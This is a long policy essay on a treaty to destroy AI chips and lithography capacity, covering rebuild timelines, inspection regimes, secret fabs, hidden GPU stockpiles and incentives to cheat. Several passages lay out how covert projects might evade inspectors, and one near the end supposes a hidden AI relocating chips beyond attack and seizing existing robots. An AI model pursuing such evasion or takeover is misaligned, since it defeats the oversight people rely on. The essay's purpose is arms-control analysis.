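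China has moved its immersion DUV machines from prototypes to limited production, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, July 2026). The target is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, was founded in 2002 and still has almost no market share. China has done much better with the tools that etch wafers and deposit materials on them.

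A country rebuilding after a treaty would lack some of the help that China has had. China has hired former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. According to Patel and colleagues, its fabs often put a Chinese tool next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that engineers can calibrate the new tool against one that works. After a thorough demolition, there would be no working tool to compare it with. But China has had to work without the cooperation of ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers, whereas the Netherlands, Germany and their allies could try to bring those companies back together. The treaty would also have to cover the Shenzhen prototype, or China would start years ahead of everyone else.

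### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of what ASML's teams know is tacit, learned through practice and never written down. An EUV machine has about 700,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*). If one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. Getting the parts to work together is even harder than making them, because each one produces heat, vibration or contamination that can disturb the others. Engineers learned to manage this over decades of tests and failures, and, as at TSMC, no single person knows the whole process.

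Keeping a machine running takes similar skill. ASML has roughly 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, and each trains for close to a year before working alone. One engineer prevented a breakdown by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose. Suppliers also spend many years developing photoresists and mask blanks for particular machines. A country that rebuilt the machine would still have to get the materials, masks and other tools working with it.

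Gilli and colleagues conclude that China cannot copy EUV quickly by studying a machine, obtaining its blueprints or hiring engineers. Their argument is strongest for machines that match ASML's speed and reliability, but hiring engineers evidently helped a great deal in building a working prototype. According to TrendForce (2025), a market-research firm, the Reuters investigation found that the Shenzhen project would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff, some of whom worked under false names.

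No one has measured how quickly a lithography team would lose its knowledge, but other industries give some idea. The economist Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost nearly 40 percent of its accumulated production experience each year while building the L-1011 airliner. At that rate, less than a tenth would remain after five years. Benkard inferred this from the hours of labour each aircraft took, so the estimate measures lost efficiency at a company that could still build the plane.

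The United States lost some of the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads, after production stopped in 1989. When it needed the material again in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it were gone and few records remained. Chemists eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even good records might not have mentioned it.

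An organisation that survives can train newcomers quickly. ASML reported that about 40 percent of its 24,900 employees at the end of 2019, the year the first EUV products went on sale, had been there for less than two years. Keeping even a small core of experienced engineers together could therefore save years of rebuilding.

Engineers would still remember their work after their teams were dispersed, so if the treaty failed after two years, a government could hire many of them back. After 20 years, many of the senior engineers would have retired or died, and the others would be out of practice. The longer the treaty lasted, the longer rebuilding would take, provided that inspectors noticed any attempt to reassemble the teams in secret.

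### Three timelines

The table applies the formula to three cases and gives the results in years from the decision to rebuild. All the figures are rough judgements. They assume that DUV fabs are not available as a shortcut and that chip design and data centres never delay the rest of the rebuilding.

| Stage | Fabs destroyed, EUV machines kept | EUV machines also destroyed, makers intact | Makers closed, teams dispersed |
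|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 0.5–1 | 2–4 | 8–15 |
| Fab construction and equipment | 2–3.5 | 2–3.5 | 3–5 |
| Longer of these two | 2–3.5 | 2–4 | 8–15 |
| Raising yield | 0.5–1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Making enough chips | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 1–2 |
| Training a frontier model | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| **Total** | **3.5–6.5** | **4–8** | **10.5–21** |

If the treaty destroys only the fabs, the time to rebuild depends mainly on construction, since the machines are in storage and engineers who already know the process can raise yields quickly. The total may be a slight overestimate, because the building times for TSMC's fabs already include some work on yield.

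Destroying the EUV machines as well would add only about six months to a year and a half, because ASML could make new ones while the fabs were being built. Assembling a machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation, and customers normally wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. The table's estimate is two to four years because many suppliers would have to restart production. ASML could keep most of its staff during the treaty only if it could still sell other products, such as DUV machines, or if a government paid to retain them.

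Closing the makers and dispersing their teams adds much more, roughly 6 to 13 years. The estimate of 8 to 15 years for new machines is based on the forecasts for China and on ASML's history. ASML took 12 years to go from forming a prototype team to shipping a production machine. Progress would also be slower once the new machines arrived, because the fabs' engineers would be out of practice and there would be few machines at first.

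Only this last case matches the commenter's figure of 10 to 20 years. If a treaty publicly scrapped lithography machines but left ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf able to replace them, governments would have less than half that time to revive the agreement.

### What could make rebuilding faster

Surviving DUV fabs would be the biggest shortcut to rebuilding. If governments destroyed the DUV machines too, those machines would be easier to rebuild than EUV ones, but China's experience suggests that rebuilding them without Zeiss could still take many years. Other methods look less promising. China has an electron-beam machine called Xizhi, but advanced chipmaking needs both speed and precision, and only EUV offers both, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

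Documents would help too. Patents, textbooks and scientific papers exist in too many copies for any treaty to remove them all, and some confidential drawings would probably survive. Engineers would also know that EUV works, so governments would be less likely to give up after early failures. These advantages could save years of research into the wrong methods, but they would not supply the tacit knowledge.

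A government that feared losing an AI race could spend far more than ASML did. ASML's €6 billion over 17 years is about 1 percent of what the five largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people and produced atomic bombs in about three years by trying several methods at once. A crash programme could likewise pay for several competing light sources, including ones powered by particle accelerators, which Chinese researchers are already investigating. This would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong design, but engineers would still have to make the chosen light source work with the rest of the lithography machine.

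AI could speed up rebuilding if the treaty left enough chips to run existing models. These models could search old documents, design parts and trace the causes of defects. They might also replace some of the lost experts, especially if companies had trained them on internal engineering records before the treaty.

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States expects that even if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip production would grow by only about 17 or 18 percent a year instead of 14. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and engineers have to make real wafers to find out what goes wrong, because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 that no simulation predicts.

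Suppose raising the yield takes ten rounds, each with three months of production and one month of analysis, for a total of 40 months. If AI did the analysis instantly, the work would still take 30 months. If it also chose better experiments and needed only five rounds, the work would take 15 months. The engineer's argument is convincing about the length of each round, but much less so about the number of rounds.

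The estimate is also about expanding an industry that already has its machines and experts. Reinventing EUV would involve more design and diagnosis, where AI should help more. With AI, a large budget and some of the original engineers, a country might rebuild the machines in five years instead of eight. That would reduce the shortest total for the dispersed case from 10.5 years to 7.5.

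## Verifying the destruction and watching for new factories

A long rebuild time helps only if other governments notice the rebuilding early. If rebuilding took eight years and a country worked on a secret fab for five of them before anyone found out, the others would have three years left to respond. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm the destruction and then keep looking for new factories as long as the treaty lasted.

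Dismantling makes part of the inspectors' job simpler. Under a monitoring treaty, they have to work out what millions of chips are computing. Under the "Chip Production Moratorium" outlined in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), they would only need to know whether anyone was making new cutting-edge chips. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could check this independently "with ease". They rate the technology for spotting new fabs, and for confirming that old ones have shut down, as ready to use. Controlling equipment and materials, and inspecting fabs that are still running, would take significant further work. Their optimism is therefore easier to accept for a treaty that closes fabs than for one that converts them and keeps them running.

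### From declarations to closed sites

Inspectors would start with declarations. The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It gives each country 120 days to register the type, location and serial numbers of the chips in its large clusters, and requires updates every 90 days. A dismantling treaty would need a similar register of lithography machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches an agreement that includes one. ASML knows where it delivered its roughly 370 EUV machines, so inspectors could visit them all. DUV machines are far more numerous and many have been resold, so a list of them would be less reliable at the start.

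There are too many chips to check individually while they wait for the shredder. Baker suggests that inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If part of a stockpile is missing, the chance that they notice is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(chips checked)

Suppose a warehouse should hold 100,000 chips but 1,000 are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the inventory, their chance of discovering the loss is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only 100 are missing, that chance falls to 26 percent. Random checks would probably expose a large theft, but inspectors might not discover a small one until they counted the chips at the shredder.

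The MIRI draft forbids destroying AI chips without inspectors present, because a government could otherwise report that it had melted chips and secretly keep them. Baker would add unattended cameras at the destruction sites. Baker's alternative to destruction is to store equipment until it is obsolete, but that would take a long time if nobody was making anything better. Inspectors would need to account for a lithography machine's mirrors and light source separately. The work of declaring and destroying hardware would end with the last item on the register, apart from any hardware found later.

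Inspectors would need to watch closed fabs for longer. While the machines are still inside, they would have to guard the site day and night. Once the machines are gone, satellite images and electricity records should reveal any attempt to refit the building. Occasional visits would still be worth the small cost, because a government could reuse the cleanroom and save some construction time. Inspectors could stop monitoring the site once the owner had demolished the cleanroom.

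### Controlling what a new fab would need

Some controls would have to last as long as the treaty, because a new fab needs a constant supply of parts and materials. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a useful model. As Baker describes it, Iran needed approval from a commission acting for the UN Security Council before importing a wide range of nuclear-related goods. A similar system for chipmaking goods would require buyers to identify themselves and state what the goods were for. Buying them any other way would itself be a violation, so investigators would not have to prove what the buyer intended to make.

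The inputs differ in how much a suspicious order would reveal:

| Input | Main suppliers | Legitimate buyers after an EUV ban | What an unexplained order would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss | Almost none | An attempt to build an EUV machine |
| Lasers for EUV light sources | Trumpf | None for the complete system; industry uses related lasers | Probably the same |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Almost none | A working EUV machine |
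| DUV photoresist | The same companies and others | Every permitted DUV fab | Little, unless the buyer has no known fab |
| 300 mm wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Most of the chip industry | Little, unless the buyer has no known fab |
| DUV spare parts | ASML, Nikon and their suppliers | Every permitted DUV fab | An undeclared machine, if orders exceed normal wear |

Wafers are the least useful of these for catching a small project. The world's fabs use millions of them a month, so an extra thousand would hardly show in the sales figures. Photoresist is more useful because it typically keeps for only six months to a year, even in cold storage. A secret fab could stockpile wafers before the treaty began, but it would have to keep getting fresh photoresist.

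Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a system for tracking materials and components would take one to three years to set up. They are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Finished optics and EUV photoresist are clearly specific enough, but silicon and quartz probably aren't, which weakens Krueger's case for going as far back in the supply chain as the mines at Spruce Pine.

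Japan, the Netherlands and Germany could run most of the system, because the main suppliers are there. But inspectors can't use export controls to track goods that a country makes for itself. China already produces much of its own etching and deposition equipment, so inspectors would have to visit Chinese suppliers as well as check customs records.

### Fabs that keep running

Any fab that stays open needs permanent checks. Baker lists several that have counterparts in nuclear inspections. Instruments on the machines could count the wafers that pass through. Inspectors could compare the building with its floor plan to look for hidden rooms, and guards at the gates could check what goes in and out.

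Inspectors could also account for wafers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for uranium. Every wafer that enters a fab should leave as finished chips or scrap. Suppose a fab processes 50,000 wafers a month and 1 percent are unaccounted for. With 60 large processors on each wafer, half of them working, the 500 missing wafers could yield 15,000 processors a month. If each were as good as Nvidia's A100, a year's output would equal about 56,000 H100s. Inspectors would therefore need to account for nearly every wafer, including broken ones. Wafers are easier to track than nuclear material because they are solid objects that can carry serial numbers, while some nuclear material sticks to pipes or stays dissolved in liquids.

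The number of inspections looks manageable. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020, and weekly visits to 50 fabs would come to 2,600 a year. Companies might object more to showing inspectors their designs and masks, which are valuable trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a small group of experts from each country review them under strict security.

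### Is a secret fab easier to find than a secret data centre?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think a fab that could produce frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. If dangerous AI came to need less compute, a smaller and cruder fab might be enough. Even then, they argue, the fab would be larger and easier to find than a data centre big enough to break the treaty. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. How difficult it would be depends partly on which signs inspectors look for.

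Electricity use is a poor way to detect small fabs. In 2023 TSMC used roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours and shipped the equivalent of about 12 million 300 mm wafers, or around 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer. At that rate, a fab processing 1,000 wafers a month would draw less than 3 megawatts. A small fab would be less efficient, so 5 to 10 megawatts is a safer guess. With the same yield as before, it could make 360,000 A100-class processors a year, equal to about 112,000 H100s. Running all 360,000 would take nearly 150 megawatts, so electricity use would be much more likely to reveal the data centre than the fab.

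Satellites have a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The main clue was cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a large array of cooling towers looks unusual beside such a small building. A fab would need a bigger building, because even a small production line requires at least one of each type of machine. But many factories are that big, and from above a fab may look much like a pharmaceutical plant.

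Water is a slightly better clue. Fabs repeatedly rinse wafers with highly purified water. TSMC expected its first Arizona fab to need about 18,000 cubic metres a day. At the same rate per wafer, a fab making 1,000 wafers a month might need 900 cubic metres a day, as much as a town of several thousand people. Drug makers also use highly purified water, and a fab can recycle most of its supply, so water use would justify an inspection but would not prove whether a site is a fab.

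Inspectors would have the best chance of finding a secret fab through its suppliers and staff. A fab needs hundreds of specialised machines, followed by years of parts and materials, whereas a data centre needs chips, which its owner may already have, and ordinary electrical and cooling equipment. A small data centre might employ 50 people, while a fab and its suppliers could easily need 3,000. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year, the data centre would have a 95 percent chance of staying secret for that year, and the fab only 5 percent.

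Those odds depend on a guess about how often people talk, and the Shenzhen EUV project suggests a much lower rate. Its prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025), yet the programme and its thousands of engineers stayed out of public view for about six years. If 3,000 people took part throughout, one public leak in six years is a rate of about 1 in 18,000 per person per year. But foreign intelligence agencies may have known much earlier, and the engineers had no protected way to report the work. The MIRI draft would let whistleblowers and their families claim asylum, and confidentiality agreements would not bind them. Still, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it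 depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

Nuclear inspectors have had trouble with undeclared sites too. Baker found that the IAEA's original system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. Other countries discovered those weapons programmes, or the governments running them gave them up, before they produced a bomb. The IAEA gained wider powers after Iraq came close to building a bomb in 1991, and Baker knows of no major failure in countries that accepted those powers. But nuclear inspectors can also detect particles that escape from enrichment plants, whereas the closest equivalent for fabs is chemical waste, which looks much the same whether a fab is legal or not.

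Inspectors need the right to visit sites they suspect. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country if a majority of the treaty's governing council approves, and the country must grant access within 24 hours. A cheat might remove a rack of chips in that time, but nobody could clear out a working fab. Inspectors can therefore follow up a slow or uncertain lead on a fab and still find the evidence.

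### Chemical weapons, missiles and German factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because it required countries to destroy both the weapons and the plants that made them. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. They declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed in July 2023 that all of it had been destroyed. Members also declared 97 production facilities, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses. Inspectors kept the right to enter each converted plant for ten years.

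The final deadline for destroying chemical weapons was 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, mainly because burning or neutralising nerve agents near towns is dangerous and controversial. AI chips would be far easier to destroy. Inspections continue after the stockpiles are gone because civilian chemical plants can make ingredients for weapons. The OPCW carried out 241 inspections of civilian industry in 2019. A dismantling treaty would also need permanent inspections of any fabs it left open.

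Syria is the Chemical Weapons Convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017. After the government fell in 2024, the OPCW suspected there were more than 100 chemical weapons sites, many more than Syria had declared. The convention allows challenge inspections, but no member requested one in its first 25 years, partly because governments feared a political fight.

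A chemical weapons workshop is much smaller than a fab and easier to hide, so the comparison with chemical weapons makes a chip treaty look harder to verify than it would be. The comparison also understates the political difficulty, because most armies had come to see little use for chemical weapons, while governments and companies now see AI chips as essential.

The INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, shows how quickly two willing rivals can destroy weapons. By mid-1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, by burning, crushing, exploding or launching them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, credits new methods of checking missiles with helping to make the agreement possible. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's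 missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors checked what left the plant. Inspectors at a converted fab would similarly have to tell permitted products from banned ones.

The inspections expired in 2001, and Russia later developed a new missile in breach of the treaty. According to Baker, American officials took about five years after development began to accuse Russia, partly because the early tests did not clearly break the rules. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. A similar delay in accusing a country of rebuilding would use up most of the four to eight years that rebuilding would take if ASML and its suppliers had survived, but less than half of the 10 to 20 years it would take if governments had closed them. This is a strong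 argument for closing the suppliers and for never letting the inspections expire.

The comparison with the INF Treaty fails because its parties gave up less. The missiles belonged to governments and earned no money, and both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. They could also remove the warheads and guidance systems before destroying a missile, which would be like letting ASML keep the mirrors from its lithography machines. A dismantling treaty would require countries to give up the most valuable parts of a private industry.

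The dismantling of German industry after 1945 is a warning about costs. In March 1946 the occupying powers planned to cut heavy industry to about half its 1938 level and to dismantle or destroy some 1,500 plants. They limited steel output to 5.8 million tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of the pre-war amount. But Germany could not buy enough food without exports, so British and American taxpayers paid for it. The rest of Western Europe also needed German coal and steel to recover. The Western powers raised the limits in 1947 and took many plants off the list in 1949, by which time they were more worried about the Soviet Union. They eventually removed equipment from 706 plants in the western zones. In 1950 West Germany made about 12 million tonnes of steel, double the original limit for the whole country.

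Enforcement was easier in Germany than it would be under any treaty, because armies occupied the country and nobody had to search for the steelworks. The programme shrank because the occupiers no longer wanted to pay for it. The closest parallel is a ban on all DUV production, since almost every industry needs older chips, much as every industry needed steel. An EUV ban would harm fewer industries, but a country could not recover from it just by reopening its factories. German engineers kept their skills and could soon buy new equipment, whereas a chipmaker would have to wait for someone to reinvent the lithography machines.

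### Monitoring the engineers

In his post *systematically dismantle the ai compute*, Krueger accepts that dismantling might require governments to monitor people who had worked in the relevant industries, to make sure they were not starting again in secret. He adds that this "wouldn't require anything approaching mass surveillance".

The number of people to monitor depends on whose knowledge matters. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. That seems low for a treaty meant to prevent rebuilding, since ASML alone has about 10,000 support engineers and TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. Even 100,000 people would be about one in 80,000 of the world's population, so Krueger is right that monitoring them would not be mass surveillance. It could still be oppressive for the people monitored, most of whom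 would have done nothing wrong.

The MIRI draft allows inspectors to interview people who have worked on restricted research and to monitor their employment and whereabouts. Restricted research includes advances in making AI chips, so these powers would cover many chip engineers as well as AI researchers. Barnett and colleagues rightly rate such tracking as technologically ready, but their rating doesn't cover whether a free country should do it.

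A milder approach would be to have engineers declare their employer every year. No individual can rebuild an EUV machine, so governments need to notice when many former colleagues gather in one place, and yearly declarations might be enough. A state that wanted to cheat would falsify its declarations, so they would work best for engineers living elsewhere whom such a state might try to recruit. Governments could also offer the engineers good jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Because skills fade without practice, governments could stop monitoring people who had been out of the industry for ten years or so.

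### Surveillance and concentrated power

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people exaggerate how intrusive chip controls would be. He compares Plan A's rules with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not created a police state. He thinks AI chips should be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories with larger owners. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for strictness of regulation, though the estimates he collected varied widely. He adds that American rules already make chipmakers vouch for the physical security of the sites where their chips go.

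But Alexander is defending a plan that keeps the industry running. Dismantling is a prohibition, and he notes that banning cocaine led to unannounced police raids, street searches and powerful drug cartels. A chip ban could also create a black market, especially for existing chips. It should be smaller than the cocaine market, because poor farmers can grow coca, while nobody can make new AI chips without a fab.

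Critics of compute controls worry more about who would be in charge. Whoever decides which chips may run controls something much of the economy depends on, and could use that power to stay in office. These critics also reject the comparison with uranium, because a government can control nuclear fuel without watching the people who use the electricity, but may have to examine what all users of AI chips are doing to stop dangerous uses. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, also warn that it could centralise information and power. They would limit verification to very large amounts of compute and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

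The objection about users applies more to a monitoring treaty than to dismantling. If the chips no longer exist, nobody has to inspect what people run on them, and a would-be dictator has less computing power to seize. The danger is greatest where the treaty makes exceptions. If armies or intelligence agencies kept a few thousand chips, they would have a capability that nobody else could match. The inspectorate would also have considerable power. In the MIRI draft, its head could tighten or loosen some limits immediately, and the changes could stand for 30 days before the governing council had to approve them. With almost no chips left to regulate, negotiators would have less need for such emergency powers and could leave them out.

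Krueger thinks waiting would be worse for liberty. If dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build every year, governments will have to watch more and more people, and removing the hardware early might prevent this. Barnett and colleagues similarly expect that regulating dangerous AI after someone has built it would require much more invasive measures. Both arguments assume that dangerous AI will continue to need large amounts of specialised hardware. If better algorithms made it possible to build dangerous AI with a few old chips or gaming computers, closing the fabs would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have a reason to search ordinary offices and homes.

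## Hidden chips, countries outside the treaty and the use of force

Even good inspectors would miss some chips, and some governments would refuse to sign. Destroying the world's lawful compute would make both problems worse in one way, because whoever still had compute would face little competition.

### The 100,000-GPU objection

The main objection in the AI Futures Project's reply to the July commenter's proposal to dismantle the supply chain was that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a large one after a shutdown. The reply included a hypothetical scenario set in 2040, when the economy has recovered from losing its chips and talks about restarting AI are making no progress. Since 2030, a covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient. It is a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably reach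 superintelligence a few years after that.

The difference comes from how much compute everyone else has. In Plan A the world owns about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 100,000 hidden chips would be one in 2,000, and that share would shrink as both countries kept building. If a treaty instead destroyed 99 percent of a stock of 50 million and allowed the rest only in clusters of 16, the same hidden chips would equal a fifth of all lawful compute. Together they would form a cluster more than 6,000 times the size of any lawful one, and no other country could quickly train a model to match one trained on them.

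A hidden stock of that size is plausible. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of each country's chips at the end of 2026, they would miss roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 75,000 in China.

### What 100,000 chips could do

At 50 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. That would not produce superintelligence, since neither Grok 4, released in July 2025, nor the stronger models released since are superintelligent. On the same chips, a run ten times as large would take more than three years, and one a hundred times as large would take 32 years. Developers also need chips for experiments to find out which methods work, so a covert project could not devote all its chip time to one large run.

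Its chips would also wear out. At a loss of 9 percent a year, the rate implied by Meta's failure data, about 39,000 of the 100,000 would still work after ten years. Running continuously for the decade, the chips would perform about 10^28 FLOP in total, enough for 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a single run will reach 10^28 FLOP around mid-2027.

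But this comparison is too reassuring, because a covert project is unlikely to start by repeating Grok 4. A trained model is a file, so the project could keep copies of the best models from before the treaty and try to improve them. Better algorithms would also let it do more with the remaining chips. The 39,000 surviving chips could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. With the hundredfold gain in the reply's story, that run in 2040 would be equivalent to 5 × 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2030.

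It is unknown whether that would be enough. Scher and colleagues set their training limit far below current practice partly because nobody can say what scale of training makes a model dangerous. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of almost 60,000 in a decade. The reply's factor of 10 to 100 evidently assumes that a small, isolated team with few chips would make much slower progress.

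### AI 2040's covert-project model

The AI 2040 scenario models secret projects under Plan A. It assumes that a government trains military AI on the 1.5 percent of its chips that inspectors miss. *Introducing Plan A* reports that, in this model, it would take "somewhere north of a decade" before the hidden AI could start an intelligence explosion. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

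One reader of the scenario questioned why superintelligence would take more than ten years if China cheats but only about one if the countries race. In the race version, it arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause would have taken full effect. In the version where China cheats, the reader worked out a date of about 2044, even though Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms and the cheats could read them all.

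The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives most of the progress. The covert project in that version has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Before the pause, AI research used about 100 million, roughly half the world's total and 200 times as many as the covert project has. Plan A is also meant to limit what cheaters can learn, by getting most of its lawful progress from extra chips instead of better algorithms.

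The project's best guess is that a secret effort would have about a 10 percent chance of building AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The chance that the whole agreement would break down or badly decay by then is several times higher. The scenario assumes that by 2040, lie detectors and new ways of checking computer use have made both governments very confident that no covert project exists. Those inventions come from the advanced AI that Plan A keeps running, so a world that had destroyed its chips could not count on having them.

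It is unclear how well the model applies to dismantling, as the member who raised the 100,000-GPU objection acknowledged. A dismantling treaty would leave cheats with fewer ideas to copy, since hardly anyone could test new algorithms on a large scale. But it would also give them more time, because its supporters hope for a pause of many decades, while Plan A is meant to end before a covert project could succeed. A hidden project that needs 15 years is therefore a minor threat to Plan A but a serious one to a dismantling treaty, unless its chips fail or someone finds it.

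### Wear, discovery and a shortage of robots

The July commenter thought that GPUs mostly break after about five years of use and that a covert project could not buy new ones. The evidence on chip lifetimes suggests a slower decline. At a loss of 9 percent a year, about 15,000 of 100,000 chips would be left after 20 years. That is still a steep fall for a project that needs ever more computing power, and the project could reverse it only by building a secret fab.

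Another participant in the AI 2040 discussion gave reasons why hidden stocks might shrink even if the chips lasted. Hiding them could come to seem more outrageous over time. New leaders and staff would keep taking over, and any of them might change their mind or reveal the secret. The owners would be tempted to sell to a buyback scheme, and intelligence agencies would go on collecting clues. These are guesses about politics, and they apply less to Plan A because it is supposed to last only until about 2040.

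The commenter put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70 percent, without saying how. The leak rates discussed earlier allow a rough check. If 1,000 people worked on the project for ten years and each had a 1 in 18,000 chance of exposing it in any year, a rate based on the Shenzhen lithography programme, the chance of exposure would be 43 percent. At 1 in 1,000, exposure would be almost certain. Electricity use would add to the risk, because 100,000 running H100s need about 160 megawatts, which would be much harder to explain once other large data centres had closed. So 70 percent looks reasonable for a project of this size, though it is less reassuring if discovery takes until the ninth year.

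The commenter's last reply was that even a successful project might not be able to do much with its AI. A clever AI is usually expected to achieve military dominance by using robots to build more robots, chip factories and drone armies. In a world without advanced compute or robotics, other countries would notice such a build-up and bomb it, unless the AI could build "invincible nanobot-armies in a basement". The commenter considered Plan A the more vulnerable of the two plans, because a hidden AI could work out how to move a few percent of the enormous lawful stock of chips out of reach of attack, and then take over existing robots.

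This argument is persuasive about conquest by industry, but other dangers don't require robots. Scher and colleagues write that powerful AI could make it easier to engineer pathogens, launch large cyberattacks and spread propaganda, among other things. A country that had given up its own AI would have to defend itself against these with people and old software.

### The incentive to cheat

All of this matters less if neither government wants to cheat. The July commenter believed that neither would, because a United States and a China that had blown up their own lithography machines would be afraid of AI. Someone else objected that "the game theory doesn't work out this way", because each country can always gain power over the other by building AI somewhat more capable than would be best for both. On this argument, if the two countries were more afraid, they would agree on a lower limit and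 then break it.

A simple game shows when this is right. Suppose a country gains 10 points from a secret lead in AI and its rival loses 10, while a catastrophe takes 100 points from each. If both cheat, each is equally likely to win the lead, and either project can cause the catastrophe. The table shows country A's average score at two levels of risk per project, ignoring the chance that cheating is discovered.

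| | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country cheats | 0 | 0 |
| Only A cheats | +4.5 | −12 |
| Only B cheats | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both cheat | −9.75 | −36 |

At a 5 percent risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by cheating whatever B does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. At 20 percent, A does better by complying, even if it is sure that B is cheating. With these numbers, A's better choice switches from cheating to complying at a risk of about 10 percent. Fear can therefore remove the incentive to cheat, if leaders fear their own project as much as their rival's.

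The objection is stronger when countries can cheat in small steps. Keeping a few thousand chips in a military bunker, or running a slightly better model on them, gives a small advantage and carries almost no risk of catastrophe. Fear of catastrophe would deter countries from the last step towards superintelligence much more than from the first steps, and a government that had taken the first steps could take the last one if its leaders changed their minds.

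Discovery changes the sums even where fear is weak. Let p be the chance that others find the project before it succeeds, and r the risk of catastrophe. Cheating alone then pays only if:

(1 − p) × [(1 − r) × value of the lead − r × cost of catastrophe] > p × cost of punishment

With a risk of 5 percent, a 70 percent chance of discovery and a punishment of 5, the left side is 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 and the right side is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the country doesn't cheat, though it would if there were no punishment.

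The July commenter also pointed out that countries sometimes keep their word when they gain nothing by it. The objector agreed but called this a separate matter, because whether governments respect a limit depends on honour and transparency, not on the fear that determines where they want it set. Relying on fear alone would be demanding, as another participant noted about a related case. Both governments would have to be so worried that each refused to run a superintelligence even when it knew the other could do so in secret, and they would have to stay that worried through several changes of leadership.

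### Countries outside the treaty

A treaty between the United States and China would cover about 82 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. The other 18 percent would be 9 million H100-equivalents out of a stock of 50 million, which is 18 times what would remain worldwide after a 99 percent cut. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany would also have to join, because most of the fabs and machine makers are there. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

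MIRI argues that a coalition can work without every country, as long as it includes those that have the chips or can make them. The coalition would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would stop them from renting its computers remotely. Outsiders would be left with whatever chips they already had, which would wear out and become obsolete.

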